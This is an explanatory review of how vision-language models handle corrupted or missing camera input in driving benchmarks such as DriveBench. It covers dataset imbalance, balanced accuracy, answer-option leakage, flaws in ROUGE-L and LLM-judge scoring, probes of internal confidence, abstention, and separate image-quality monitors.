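
A model can use an image in one context and ignore it in another. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers. Models were about equally accurate on both images when shown each one alone, with differences of 0.1 to 6.3 points. Shi and colleagues then let a model reason about the first image, silently replaced it with the second, and added a sentence in which the model appeared to decide to check the image again.

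Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% on the second images alone but only 34.1% after the swap. Its accuracy recovered to 85.4% when the user sent a new message asking it to look again. The model could read the new image, and its earlier reasoning was still in context when it recovered, so neither poor vision nor the length of the text explains the failure. Shi and colleagues found that the user's request greatly increased the model's attention to the image, while the model's own statement that it would check again barely increased it.

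Models trained to reason at length were more vulnerable to having the image replaced in the middle of an answer. The swap lowered accuracy by 48.3 points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B and 17.9 points for the ordinary version. Shi and colleagues tested only open models, because commercial services don't allow this kind of swap.

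## How do unbalanced datasets and lenient scoring hide the failure?

When most questions in a dataset have the same answer, a model can score well by giving that answer every time. In the validation set of DriveLM-nuScenes, the source of DriveBench's questions, the car goes straight in 628 of the 799 behaviour labels, so a model that always answers "going straight" gets the steering right 78.6% of the time.

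### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) computed each behaviour label from the path the car went on to take. They sorted the car's average movement into five steering bins and five speed bins, and a complete label combines the two. Xie and colleagues chart the number of labels for every combination, and those counts add up to these totals for steering.

| Steering label | Training set | Validation set |
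|---|---|---|
| Left | 130 | 22 |
| Slightly left | 245 | 51 |
| Going straight | 3,211 | 628 |
| Slightly right | 304 | 73 |
| Right | 182 | 25 |
| Total | 4,072 | 799 |

"Going straight" makes up 78.9% of the training labels, almost the same share as in the validation set. A model that learns to always give this answer would therefore be right about as often in validation as in training.

Stationary cars account for some of the imbalance, since all 135 in the validation set are labeled "going straight". Among the 664 moving cars, always answering "going straight" would still be right for 493, or 74.2%.

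A complete answer must also include the right speed, and the most common combination, going straight and driving fast, accounts for only 189 of the 799 labels (23.7%). In an early version of their paper, Xie and colleagues wrote that choosing "Going Straight" could give more than 70% accuracy on behaviour questions. That is true of the steering, but not necessarily of the whole answer. Sima and colleagues score steering and speed separately and together, and a constant answer inflates the steering score most.

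Balanced accuracy exposes the constant answer by giving every class equal weight. If there are K classes, class k has nₖ questions and the model gets cₖ of them right, then

balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ cₖ/nₖ.

The table shows this for two models on the 799 validation labels. The first always answers "going straight", and the second is a hypothetical model that can recognise turns but makes more mistakes on straight roads.

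| | Always "going straight" | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Left (22) | 0 | 14 |
| Slightly left (51) | 0 | 31 |
| Going straight (628) | 628 | 500 |
| Slightly right (73) | 0 | 44 |
| Right (25) | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 20.0% | 65.7% |

Always giving the same answer ranks first on ordinary accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is 20%, the same as random guessing among five labels, because it gets one class entirely right and the other four entirely wrong.

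The equal weighting also makes balanced accuracy noisier. One answer about a left turn moves it by 0.9 points, while one about going straight moves it by 0.03. A model that guesses turns from clues in the question can still score well on balanced accuracy without using the picture.

### What DriveLM-Agent learned

Fine-tuning on unbalanced labels teaches a model how common each answer is, in addition to anything it learns about the pictures. If the five steering labels were equally common, the uncertainty about the answer without a picture would be 2.32 bits. With the actual training counts, it is about 1.15 bits, so the maximum reduction in training loss from using the picture is about half as large.

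The perception questions, which ask how nearby road users are moving, are even less balanced. According to Xie and colleagues, always answering "Going Ahead" would get more than 90% of them right. The table compares DriveLM-Agent's scores on clean and blank input with random guessing.

| Input | Perception accuracy (%) | Behaviour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 95.56 | 58.82 |
| Pixels set to zero | 64.91 | 28.16 |
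| Visual features set to zero | 90.72 | 35.91 |
| Random guessing | 27.55 | 23.40 |

The model's 95.56% score with clean pictures may be only slightly better than giving the same answer every time. The model scored 90.72% when its features were zero. If it always answered "going ahead" in that case, then 90.72% of the questions have that answer, and the pictures added less than five points. If it also got all of those questions right with clean pictures, it was right about only 52% of the vehicles doing something else.

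The two blank inputs probably give different results because the encoder still produces features for a black picture, and those features can change the language model's answer. Zeroed features may have no such effect, so the model gives the answer it learned to associate with the text. Xie and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the scores do show that black pictures led the model away from its default answer. Since "going ahead" was correct more than 90% of the time, the model must have failed to give that answer on at least a quarter of all questions.

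The score of 64.91 with black pictures is far below what a constant answer would get. Much of the 31-point gap between it and the clean score of 95.56 therefore reflects harm done by the black pictures rather than help from the clean ones. Comparing the clean score with that of a constant answer better shows how much the pictures help.

In DriveBench, where fewer answers are "going ahead", the same model got only 40.0% of the perception questions right with clean pictures. We would expect some drop if the model relied on the common answer, but the new mix of answers can't explain all of it. To score 95.56% on the original questions, the model must have been right about nearly all the vehicles going ahead. If it had been as accurate about those vehicles in DriveBench, they alone would have given it almost 50%. DriveBench's choice of scenes and its prompt, which also asked for an explanation,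 may have contributed to the drop.

### Other datasets, and a partial repair

BDD-X, another driving dataset, has a similar imbalance. Its labels are short descriptions of what a car is doing. Xie and colleagues charted the 38 labels that occur more than 80 times. Most describe stopping, slowing down or driving forward, and only four describe turns.

The imbalance in BDD-X is harder to measure because the labels are free text. "Is stopped", "is stationary" and "is not moving" count as separate actions, and "is stopped" appears twice, with and without a full stop. Another frequent entry is "nan", which software often uses to mark a missing value. Counting each phrase separately makes the most common answer look rarer than it is, so anyone calculating a majority-class baseline first has to group phrases that mean the same thing.

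Xie and colleagues chose scenes for DriveBench with a more even mix of answers, but deliberately kept common answers more frequent to reflect real roads. Even after this balancing, their chart of behaviour labels shows 115 of 206 cars (56%) going straight. The chart's total of 206 does not match the benchmark's 200 behaviour questions.

"Going Ahead" is still the correct answer to half the perception questions, so the accuracy to beat is 50% rather than 33%. With clean images, eight of the twelve models beat 50%, but only GPT-4o and the two sizes of Qwen2-VL beat it by more than the seven-point margin of error.

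Even those scores don't show how well the models recognised turns. Of the 200 perception questions, 100 were "going ahead" and 100 were turns, and GPT-4o got 118 right overall. If left and right turns were equally common, its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 73%. It would be 45% if GPT-4o got all the "going ahead" questions and 18 turns right, and 73% if it got all the turns and 18 "going ahead" questions right. Xie and colleagues mapped the models' answers by position in the picture, but didn't report accuracy for each class.

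Keeping the natural mix of answers gives a better estimate of how often a model would be wrong on an ordinary drive, and knowing that most cars go straight is useful to a driver too. But a driving model also has to detect the exceptions, so a benchmark with a natural mix needs to report results on them separately.

### Wrong options that give the answer away

Balancing the answers doesn't help if the wording of the options reveals which one is correct. In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this problem in questions that a VLM had written about ten-second clips that show traffic from above. Each question asked what manoeuvre a particular road user had made, and every manoeuvre was equally common in the data.

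Gemini 2.5 turned each manoeuvre label into a question and a correct answer, then used the clip and that answer to write three wrong options. Kulgod and colleagues checked that the correct answer was equally likely to appear in each position. They also read a sample of questions to look for obvious giveaways, such as wrong options of a different length.

Without the clips, models that had not trained on these questions still scored above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B 29.6%. Fine-tuning revealed a much larger bias. Kulgod and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the questions and then replaced the video input with zeros. It scored 91.9% on questions that didn't offer "agent not visible" as an option. With the clips, it scored 93.8% on the full test.

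The fine-tuned model had evidently learned to recognise how Gemini words a wrong option. Even on questions that offered "agent not visible" as a wrong option, it still picked the labelled manoeuvre 64.7% of the time without video. A blind test on models that haven't been fine-tuned can therefore miss most of the bias, because they haven't had the chance to learn it. The text-only model described earlier, which beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions, had learned from its training questions in a similar way.

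To remove the cues, Kulgod and colleagues stopped asking Gemini for wrong options. For each question, they picked three other manoeuvres and reused a correct answer that Gemini had written for another clip showing each manoeuvre, changing only the name of the road user. All four options then came from the same process, so a model could no longer identify the right one from its wording alone.

| Accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B after fine-tuning (%) | Options written by Gemini | Options borrowed from other clips |
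|---|---|---|
| With video | 93.8 | 75.7 |
| No video, "not visible" not offered | 91.9 | 27.9 |
| No video, "not visible" offered but wrong | 64.7 | 0.2 |
| No video, "not visible" correct | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Blind accuracy fell to 27.9%, only 2.9 points above chance. The 0.2% is also a good result, because with no video the model almost always chose "not visible" when it could. That is the appropriate answer without video, even though it doesn't match the label for the original clip.

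Accuracy with the video fell by 18 points from 93.8%, but some of that original score came from the wording. Also training the vision encoder and the connecting network raised the new score to 88.1%. It rose to 92.1% when Kulgod and colleagues also removed the answer options from some questions early in training, so that the model had to write the answer itself.

They report that removing options made the model less sensitive to losing the video. Their results don't support this, because blind accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step, at 30.4% compared with 27.9% when the encoder stayed fixed. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Clips filmed from above are unusual material for Gemini, so its wrong options may have been easier to spot than they would be for ordinary photographs.

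### Points for using the right phrases

Written answers need a different kind of score, and older metrics simply compare their words with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the reference has m and the answer has n, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n).

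Suppose the reference is "The action is to keep going at the same speed". The wrong answer "The action is to turn left at the same speed" shares eight words with it in order. Both texts have ten words, so the score is 16/20, or 0.80. "Carry on without slowing down, since nothing is in the way" has the right meaning but shares only "is" and "the", so it scores 4/21, or 0.19.

Fine-tuning teaches a model the phrasing of the dataset's reference answers. Xie and colleagues found that DriveLM-Agent had by far the highest word-overlap scores on DriveBench's planning questions, but no comparable lead when GPT-3.5-turbo judged the same answers. They concluded that most of its improvement from fine-tuning came from learning the answer template.

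| Model | ROUGE-L, clean | ROUGE-L, black | Model-judged score, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM-Agent | 53.1 | 46.8 | 68.7 |
| Dolphins | 12.9 | 14.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 12.3 | 13.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.4 | 75.8 |

DriveLM-Agent's ROUGE-L score with black pictures was still seven times GPT-4o's score with clean ones. GPT-4o's long, detailed answers lower its score because every extra word increases n. Eight of the twelve models scored higher on ROUGE-L with black pictures than with clean ones, so the metric is a poor measure of whether a model could see the road.

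The published ROUGE-L tables also contain at least two apparent copying errors. DriveLM-Agent's prediction scores are identical to its perception accuracy in all 17 settings, and Oryx's planning scores repeat its prediction scores. These errors don't affect the planning scores in the table above.

BLEU, another metric in DriveBench, counts matching runs of words. It ranked the models much as ROUGE-L did, but this only weakly confirms the ranking because both metrics reward the same phrases.

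### Points for a plausible explanation

A language model acting as judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. But its marks depend on its instructions, and DriveBench's make it easy for an answer to earn marks by sounding right.

On multiple-choice perception questions, a wrong choice with a perfect explanation would score the same as a correct choice with no explanation, because the choice and the explanation can each earn the same number of points. People were nearly always right with clean pictures but gave no explanations, and the judge gave them an average score of 47.7. InternVL2 averaged more than that with black pictures, although it chose correctly on less than a quarter of them.

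Some of the criteria also don't suit the question. When the judge marks a list of important objects, its instructions reserve 40 points for the car's actions and motion, and 30 for clarity and grammar. In the example with missing frames described earlier, GPT-4o scored 60, and LLaVA-NeXT scored 58 despite listing invented objects. The judge received only text, so it couldn't check the answers against the picture. In the example with water on the lens, it gave each of the same four models the same marks on every criterion as in the missing-frames example, even though the scene was different.

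Xie and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by having the judge score the same answer under different instructions. One answer, which matched the reference, recommended keeping the same speed. It scored 92 when the judge only had to rate how close it was to the reference, and 73 when the judge had detailed criteria, the question and a description of the objects.

Another answer recommended slowing down or stopping for a truck, while the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. The question was about an object in the rear camera, so the truck wasn't blocking the road ahead.

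| What the judge received | Points for the action, out of 40 | Total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, reference and answer | 35 | 86 |
| The same, plus the question | 25 | 65 |
| The same, plus the question and a description of the objects | 20 | 60 |

The judge correctly lowered its score for the wrong answer each time it received more information. But even with all the information, it gave half the available points for the action.

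Xie and colleagues found that scores spread out more when the judge had criteria, the question and a description of the scene. They treat this as a sign of better judgement. That may be right, but the wider spread may also contain more noise, and they didn't compare the scores with those of human experts.

Two other examples suggest that the judge can reward the wrong answer even with detailed instructions. In the earlier example where Qwen2-VL 72B mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign, its answer from the clean picture scored 43, while its guess from the black picture scored 77. Both answers recommended stopping or slowing down, although the correct action was to keep going at the same speed.

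In the second example, the judge scored potentially dangerous advice above harmless advice. In a dark scene, GPT-4o advised the driver to prepare to steer right. The reference answer was to turn left, and a right turn could have hit a white car, but the judge gave the advice 86. In a normally lit scene with an empty road, GPT-4o advised the driver to slow down. This was not in the reference but would have done no harm, and the judge gave it only 75.

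### Five checks on one set of results

A benchmark report can guard against most of these problems by including the number of questions in each class, the majority-class baseline, image-free accuracy, results for each class, and the number of answers that changed between conditions. Suppose Model X is 84% accurate on clean pictures and 83% in fog, while Model Y is 82% and 76% accurate. X looks more accurate and more robust. The table gives the number of correct answers behind these invented scores, with a black picture as the image-free test.

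| | Questions | X, clean | X, fog | X, black | Y, clean | Y, fog | Y, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 800 | 790 | 795 | 800 | 664 | 640 | 80 |
| Turn left | 100 | 25 | 18 | 0 | 78 | 60 | 0 |
| Turn right | 100 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 78 | 60 | 0 |
| Declined to answer | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Accuracy (%) | | 84.0 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | | 49.6 | 44.8 | 33.3 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 3.3 |

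Given the class counts, a baseline that always picks the majority class would score 80%, so on clean images X beats it by only four points and Y by two. In fog, Y falls below the baseline but still recognises 120 of the 200 turning vehicles, compared with 35 for X.

When shown black images, X answers "going ahead" every time. Y declined to answer 900 of the 1,000 questions, which makes its 8% score look like a collapse. Without the count of refusals, a reader could mistake the safer response for the worse one. Several of DriveBench's lowest scores have this problem.

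Suppose fog turned 25 of X's right answers wrong and 15 of its wrong answers right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so X's one-point drop could easily be chance. But suppose that among the turning vehicles, X lost 22 right answers and gained 7. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Fog did make X worse at recognising turns, and a few extra correct answers on the common class hid part of the damage.

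Y is not the better model for every purpose. With clean pictures, it misclassifies 136 of the 800 vehicles going ahead, compared with 10 for X. A car that brakes whenever its model predicts a turn would brake far too often with Y, but with X it would miss three-quarters of the real turns.

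## Can a model tell that its own input is corrupted?

Vision-language models often encode whether an image contains enough evidence for an answer, and many can report this when asked. They rarely mention insufficient evidence unprompted or withhold an answer because of it.

"Corruption awareness" can refer to four separate abilities. Suppose fog hides a car in a picture. The model's internal values may differ between foggy and clear pictures. It may name the fog when a tester asks what is wrong with the picture. It may mention the fog while answering a question about the car, or it may decline to say where the car is going. A vehicle benefits only if the model's output changes.

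### Naming the damage when asked

Xie and colleagues tested whether the twelve DriveBench models could identify the type of corruption, using 4,000 multiple-choice questions such as "what is the current corruption". Average accuracy ranged from 18.2% for DriveLM-Agent to 52.2% for Oryx, and GPT-4o scored 40.4%. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

| Model | Weather and light | Objects on the lens | Sensor failure | Motion blur | Transmission error | Average |
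|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 53.2 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 72.5 | 39.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 59.8 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 44.8 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 76.7 | 37.5 | 22.8 | 57.0 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.2 | 29.3 | 44.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.6 | 15.5 | 24.1 | 79.8 | 15.5 | 39.3 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 22.3 | 17.5 | 18.2 |

Across the twelve models, accuracy averaged 57% for weather and light, but 28% for transmission errors and 27% for sensor failures. Web captions mention snow far more often than bit errors, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the sensor questions also set a different task, asking how many cameras were affected when cameras had crashed or frames were missing.

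LLaVA-1.5's high scores on weather and motion blur could come from a preference for certain answers, though Xie and colleagues take them as evidence that it can detect corruption. A model that chose "motion blur" whenever it was an option would get every motion blur question right and do badly on other kinds of damage. This explanation is plausible because LLaVA-1.5 also answered "Going Ahead" to every perception question.

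The test lists no clean images, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. A model that reported fog in every picture would score perfectly on the fog images. The questions also indicate that something is wrong, which is the hardest part for a car to work out on its own.

Models can rank differently on describing the damage than on naming it. In a separate set of 3,000 questions, Xie and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions of the objects and the corruption. GPT-4o had the highest description score for objects on the lens, at 62.0 out of 100, although it had named that kind of damage correctly only 29.3% of the time. Some of those points may have come from describing the objects rather than the corruption.

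### Does a warning in the prompt reveal awareness?

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the driving questions to mention the corruption, for example by asking about important objects "in the snowy day". Accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions usually fell. Averaged over the fifteen corruptions, it dropped by 19.6 points for LLaVA-NeXT, 10.3 for Qwen2-VL 7B and 8.0 for GPT-4o, while LLaVA-1.5 13B gained 0.6.

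Some models also expressed more uncertainty or replied that they couldn't determine the answer. Xie and colleagues conclude that these models are aware of the corruption but mention it only when prompted.

The models may have expressed doubt only because the prompt mentioned corruption. The reply quoted earlier attributed the problem to "the camera crash corruption", which the model could have got from the question. The size of the drops also suggests that the wording mattered more than the picture. GPT-4o's score fell 8.7 points when the prompt mentioned brightness and 9.0 when it mentioned fog. For Qwen2-VL 7B, the drops were 9.7 and 9.5. A brightened picture usually still shows which way a car is facing, so if the models had been judging the damage from the picture, their scores should have fallen less for brightness than for fog.

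Contrary to the general trend, Qwen2-VL 72B became more accurate when the prompt mentioned a camera crash (up 7.2 points) or lost frames (up 11.0), even though these corruptions replace whole images with black. If mentioning the corruption had made the model acknowledge it, we would expect the model to decline to answer more of these questions and score lower.

The two sets of questions also differed. Fifteen copies of the 400 original perception questions would make 6,000, but the rewritten set has 5,475. LLaVA-1.5 13B's accuracy moved by as much as 2.6 points, which shouldn't happen if it kept giving the same answer to the same questions. Small changes in this experiment therefore mean little.

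A better test would also mention damage that isn't there. The table gives the percentage of questions that two invented models decline to answer.

| | Clear picture | Clear picture, prompt mentions fog | Foggy picture | Foggy picture, prompt mentions fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0 | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| Model Q | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 |

On foggy pictures, the warning raises the rate at which both P and Q decline from 1% to 20%. P declines almost as often when the warning is false, so it is mostly responding to the prompt, while Q declines far more often when the fog is real. DriveBench compares only the foggy columns, so it can't distinguish P from Q.

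### What a model's internal values can reveal

A probe trained on a model's internal values can find signs of a problem with the input that don't appear in the model's answer. Chandhok and colleagues trained such a probe using corrupted photographs. *Mirage Probes* uses the same method to study answers that may not depend on the image, a behaviour Asadi and colleagues call a mirage.

They first had each model answer every question with and without the image. They labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like" if both replies reached the same conclusion in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model replied that it couldn't answer or was uncertain because the image was missing. They excluded cases where the model answered confidently both times but the replies differed.

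They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. If some versions produced a mirage-like answer and others didn't, they kept one of each as a pair. The two examples in a pair have the same image and nearly the same question, so a probe has fewer incidental differences to learn from.

The probes read values from every layer of the language model, including the outputs of its attention heads and the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer adds to. The researchers also probed the vision encoder and the connecting network but found no signal in either. The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes trained on the pairs using the residual stream, where guessing would score 50%.

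| Model and classifier | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, words of the reply only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, linear probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, difference probe | 97.4 | 90.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words of the reply only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, linear probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, difference probe | 96.0 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

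The linear probe usually beat the classifier that saw only the words of the reply, so the model's internal values probably contain some extra information. The difference probe did much better, but it had an advantage because it subtracts the model's values without the image from its values with the image, and the model's behaviour without the image determines the label.

Some samples were also very small. The Ovis probe for MedXpertQA was trained on only 18 paired examples. The researchers tried three ways of averaging the values and reported whichever worked best, which tends to inflate results from small samples.

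The mirage-like label doesn't establish that a model ignored the image. Suppose a model is asked whether a patient's X-ray shows pneumonia. It guesses "yes" without the X-ray, then correctly sees pneumonia when given the X-ray. The two replies may match closely enough to be labeled mirage-like, even though the model used the image. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also compared inputs with and without images, so the probe results don't show that a model can detect a blurred picture or a dirty lens.

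*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) studies whether the picture contains enough evidence to answer a question, which is closer to what a driver cares about. It uses unedited photographs, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. To keep the wording from revealing which questions were answerable, the researchers trained a text-only classifier and removed the questions it could easily classify.

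They then averaged a model's internal vectors for the answerable questions and for the unanswerable ones in the training set. If d is the unit vector pointing from the unanswerable average towards the answerable one, c is the midpoint between them and σ is a scaling factor, a new question with internal vector h gets the score

z = (h − c) · d / σ.

A positive score means the model's internal state looks more like its state for answerable questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an answerable question scored higher than an unanswerable one about 90% of the time (a measure called AUROC, for which chance is 50%), even when the prompt only asked for an answer. The model evidently encoded a good deal of information about whether it could answer, but this doesn't show that the information influenced its reply.

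### Able to judge, but slow to abstain

He and Chen compared how models responded when asked a question with how they responded when asked whether it was answerable. The table shows average results in per cent for eight open models and three commercial ones.

| | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, asked the question | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Open models, asked to judge | 78.0 | 22.8 |
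| Commercial models, asked the question | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| Commercial models, asked to judge | 94.9 | 31.6 |

The answerable questions provide a control, which DriveBench lacks. Asking models to judge whether they could answer made them wrongly doubt some of these questions, but it increased correct refusals much more. The open models' overall accuracy at deciding whether to answer rose from 55.7% to 77.6%, so suggestion alone can't explain the change. The photographs weren't corrupted, though, and recognising that a question asks about something outside the picture may be easier or harder than recognising that fog has hidden it.

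The kind of question can also affect whether a model declines to answer without being prompted to. In one test, *OneScene-Bench* (2026) gave models questions about a scene without any images. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting, so it could recognise that images were missing but still gave a number for almost every counting question.

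Models may be less likely to flag a partly damaged image than a blank one. *MoHoBench* (2025), which uses questions that can't be answered from the image, found that models tended to keep answering when the image was severely degraded but declined more often when it was blank. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), blacking out part of the image raised LLaVA's false-negative rate from 8% to as much as 39%, but the model never answered "unknown". It may have treated hidden objects as absent, a dangerous mistake if the object is a pedestrian.

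Models may abstain on the wrong questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested abstention on spatial questions where an obstruction hid the evidence, measuring precision (the share of abstentions that were justified) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained). No model exceeded 55% on both.

An empty reply also isn't necessarily a refusal. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from a set of questions, GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 78.9% of cases, but it returned nothing in 38.4% of cases even with the images present. They therefore counted empty replies separately.

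### Confidence in fog and darkness

A system could also withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low. This only works if confidence falls when the picture becomes unusable.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with simulated fog and underwater scenes, using visibility in metres instead of numbered severity levels. They estimated the distance to each point in 1,000 photographs and calculated its brightness in fog as

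I = Jt + B(1 − t), with t = e^(−3.912z/V),

where J is the original brightness, B is the brightness of the fog, z is the distance and V is the visibility. An object exactly at the limit of visibility keeps 2% of its contrast. At 13.8 metres, the typical distance in these photographs, an object keeps about 37% of its contrast when visibility is 55 metres and about a trillionth when it is 1.95 metres.

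Five small open models had to identify an object in a red box from four options. Their accuracy fell halfway to chance when visibility dropped to between 12.1 and 15.9 metres. At 1.95 metres, four of the models were guessing, but they still assigned an average probability of 68–84% to their chosen answers, and the confidence they stated when asked averaged 61–100%. The fifth model's confidence followed its accuracy, though it was underconfident even in clear pictures.

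Fauzan and Surya measure this gap with

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware),

where V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance and V_aware is the visibility at which confidence has done so. For the four overconfident models, W was at least 0.79. Visibility would therefore have to fall by a further factor of at least 6.2 before their confidence caught up. That factor is the ratio of 12.1 metres to 1.95 metres, the thickest fog in the test, so the true gap could be wider.

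Giving models an explicit option to abstain worked much better. When the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", models switched to it slightly before their accuracy collapsed (W between −0.21 and −0.06). When the option was "I don't know" instead, one model switched late (W up to 0.18).

These values don't show how often a model declines to answer when the picture is clear. The halfway point for abstention is midway between the model's abstention rate on clear pictures and 100%. A model that declined to answer on 90% of clear pictures would have a halfway point of 95%, and could still have a W near zero.

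The usual fog test, ImageNet-C, would have missed the problem. Fauzan and Surya estimate that its five fog severities correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, and at those levels the models' accuracy stayed within five points of their accuracy on clean images. Another model estimated the distances, so the figures in metres are approximate, but W would not change if they were all wrong by the same factor.

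Darkness can also make both stated and internal confidence unreliable. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on 100 photographs of food with four possible labels. Under mild and moderate damage, Qwen2-VL-2B's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own words, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC usually above 0.9. Its stated confidence was almost constant and often no better than chance at separating them. In severe darkness, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its internal confidence by 6.

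The size of that collapse is uncertain. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested the same model at the same darkness setting and found 60% accuracy. Both studies describe the same selection of images, so differences in the prompt or in how the software read the answers may explain the different results.

The second study also tested whether a confidence threshold set on clean images still works on damaged ones. Ferdous set each model's threshold so that it would answer 90% of clean images. In severe glare, a compressed 2-billion-parameter model answered 65% of the images and was wrong on 12% of all images. A compressed 7-billion-parameter model answered 44% in severe glare and 39% in severe darkness, with no mistakes in either condition. This is encouraging, but no errors in 39 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

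A confidence threshold can also be useless for a model of similar size. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 99.9% confidence on 2,000 general questions about images but got 44.4% of them wrong. Every answer had at least 90% confidence, so a 90% threshold would have let every mistake through. The answers were very short, which may have inflated the confidence.

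### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can catch most degraded frames and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a camera's frames are degraded, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 frames, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 degraded frames and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
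|---|---|---|
| Degraded frames | 90 | 10 |
| Good frames | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%. In general, if p is the share of degraded frames, r the share of them that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate on good frames, the share of true alarms is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. The commercial models in He and Chen's test caught 94.9% of unanswerable questions but also declined to answer 31.6% of answerable ones. If 1% of frames were degraded, only about 3% of alarms would be correct at those rates.

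The same detector would be much more useful in a snowstorm that degraded half the frames, because about 95% of its alarms would be true. A system could also wait for three alarms in a row, which would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01% if errors in successive frames were independent. But these errors are rarely independent, since low sun or a blank tunnel wall can trigger the same false alarm in frame after frame.

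### A separate check on the camera

Ferdous recommends that any system likely to encounter severe darkness check image quality before the image reaches the model. The check can be simple, since a black frame has pixel values near zero, a frozen camera sends the same frame repeatedly, and a broken connection leaves a gap in the timestamps. A model that receives one picture at a time cannot detect a frozen camera, because each frame looks normal.

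A separate monitor can also keep working when the model fails. A VLM's answer and its report on the image's condition both depend on the same visual features, so damage that ruins one may ruin the other. Software that reads the raw pixels or the camera's status avoids this weakness, though it can make other mistakes, such as treating an ordinary night scene as a fault.

However, a monitor that measures only image quality doesn't measure whether the damage hides something the model needs. Water on the lens might cover an important car or only a patch of sky. Visible damage is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose, as the earlier results for glass blur showed. A monitor therefore needs thresholds based on the model's errors as well as on image quality.

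Combining a monitor with the model's own judgement involves a trade-off. Suppose the monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, as in the example above, and the model has a 78.0% detection rate and a 22.8% false-alarm rate, as the open models did in He and Chen's test. If the monitor's and model's errors are independent and 1% of frames are degraded, the results would be as follows, in per cent.

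| The system raises an alarm when | Degraded frames caught | Good frames flagged | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects damage | 90.0 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Either one detects damage | 97.8 | 26.7 | 4 |
| Both detect damage | 70.2 | 1.1 | 38 |

The best rule depends on what the alarm triggers. Flagging a quarter of good frames might be tolerable if the system only takes another picture, but not if the car brakes each time. The monitor could instead signal to the model which camera is damaged, but the model might then treat a clear picture as unreliable after a false alarm, as the invented Model P does.

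## What happens when a whole sensor drops out?

A detector that combines cameras with LiDAR can go from finding most objects to finding almost none when the LiDAR fails, even though every camera still works. When a car loses one sensor, another often covers the same stretch of road, but this only helps if the software can use the remaining sensor.

Most tests of sensor dropout use nuScenes, the driving dataset that DriveBench takes its scenes from. The nuScenes cars carried six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. Most of the systems tested are 3D object detectors, which output a box for each object with its position, size, direction and speed. They are research systems from 2022 to 2026, and commercial ones may behave differently.

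### One map for two sensors

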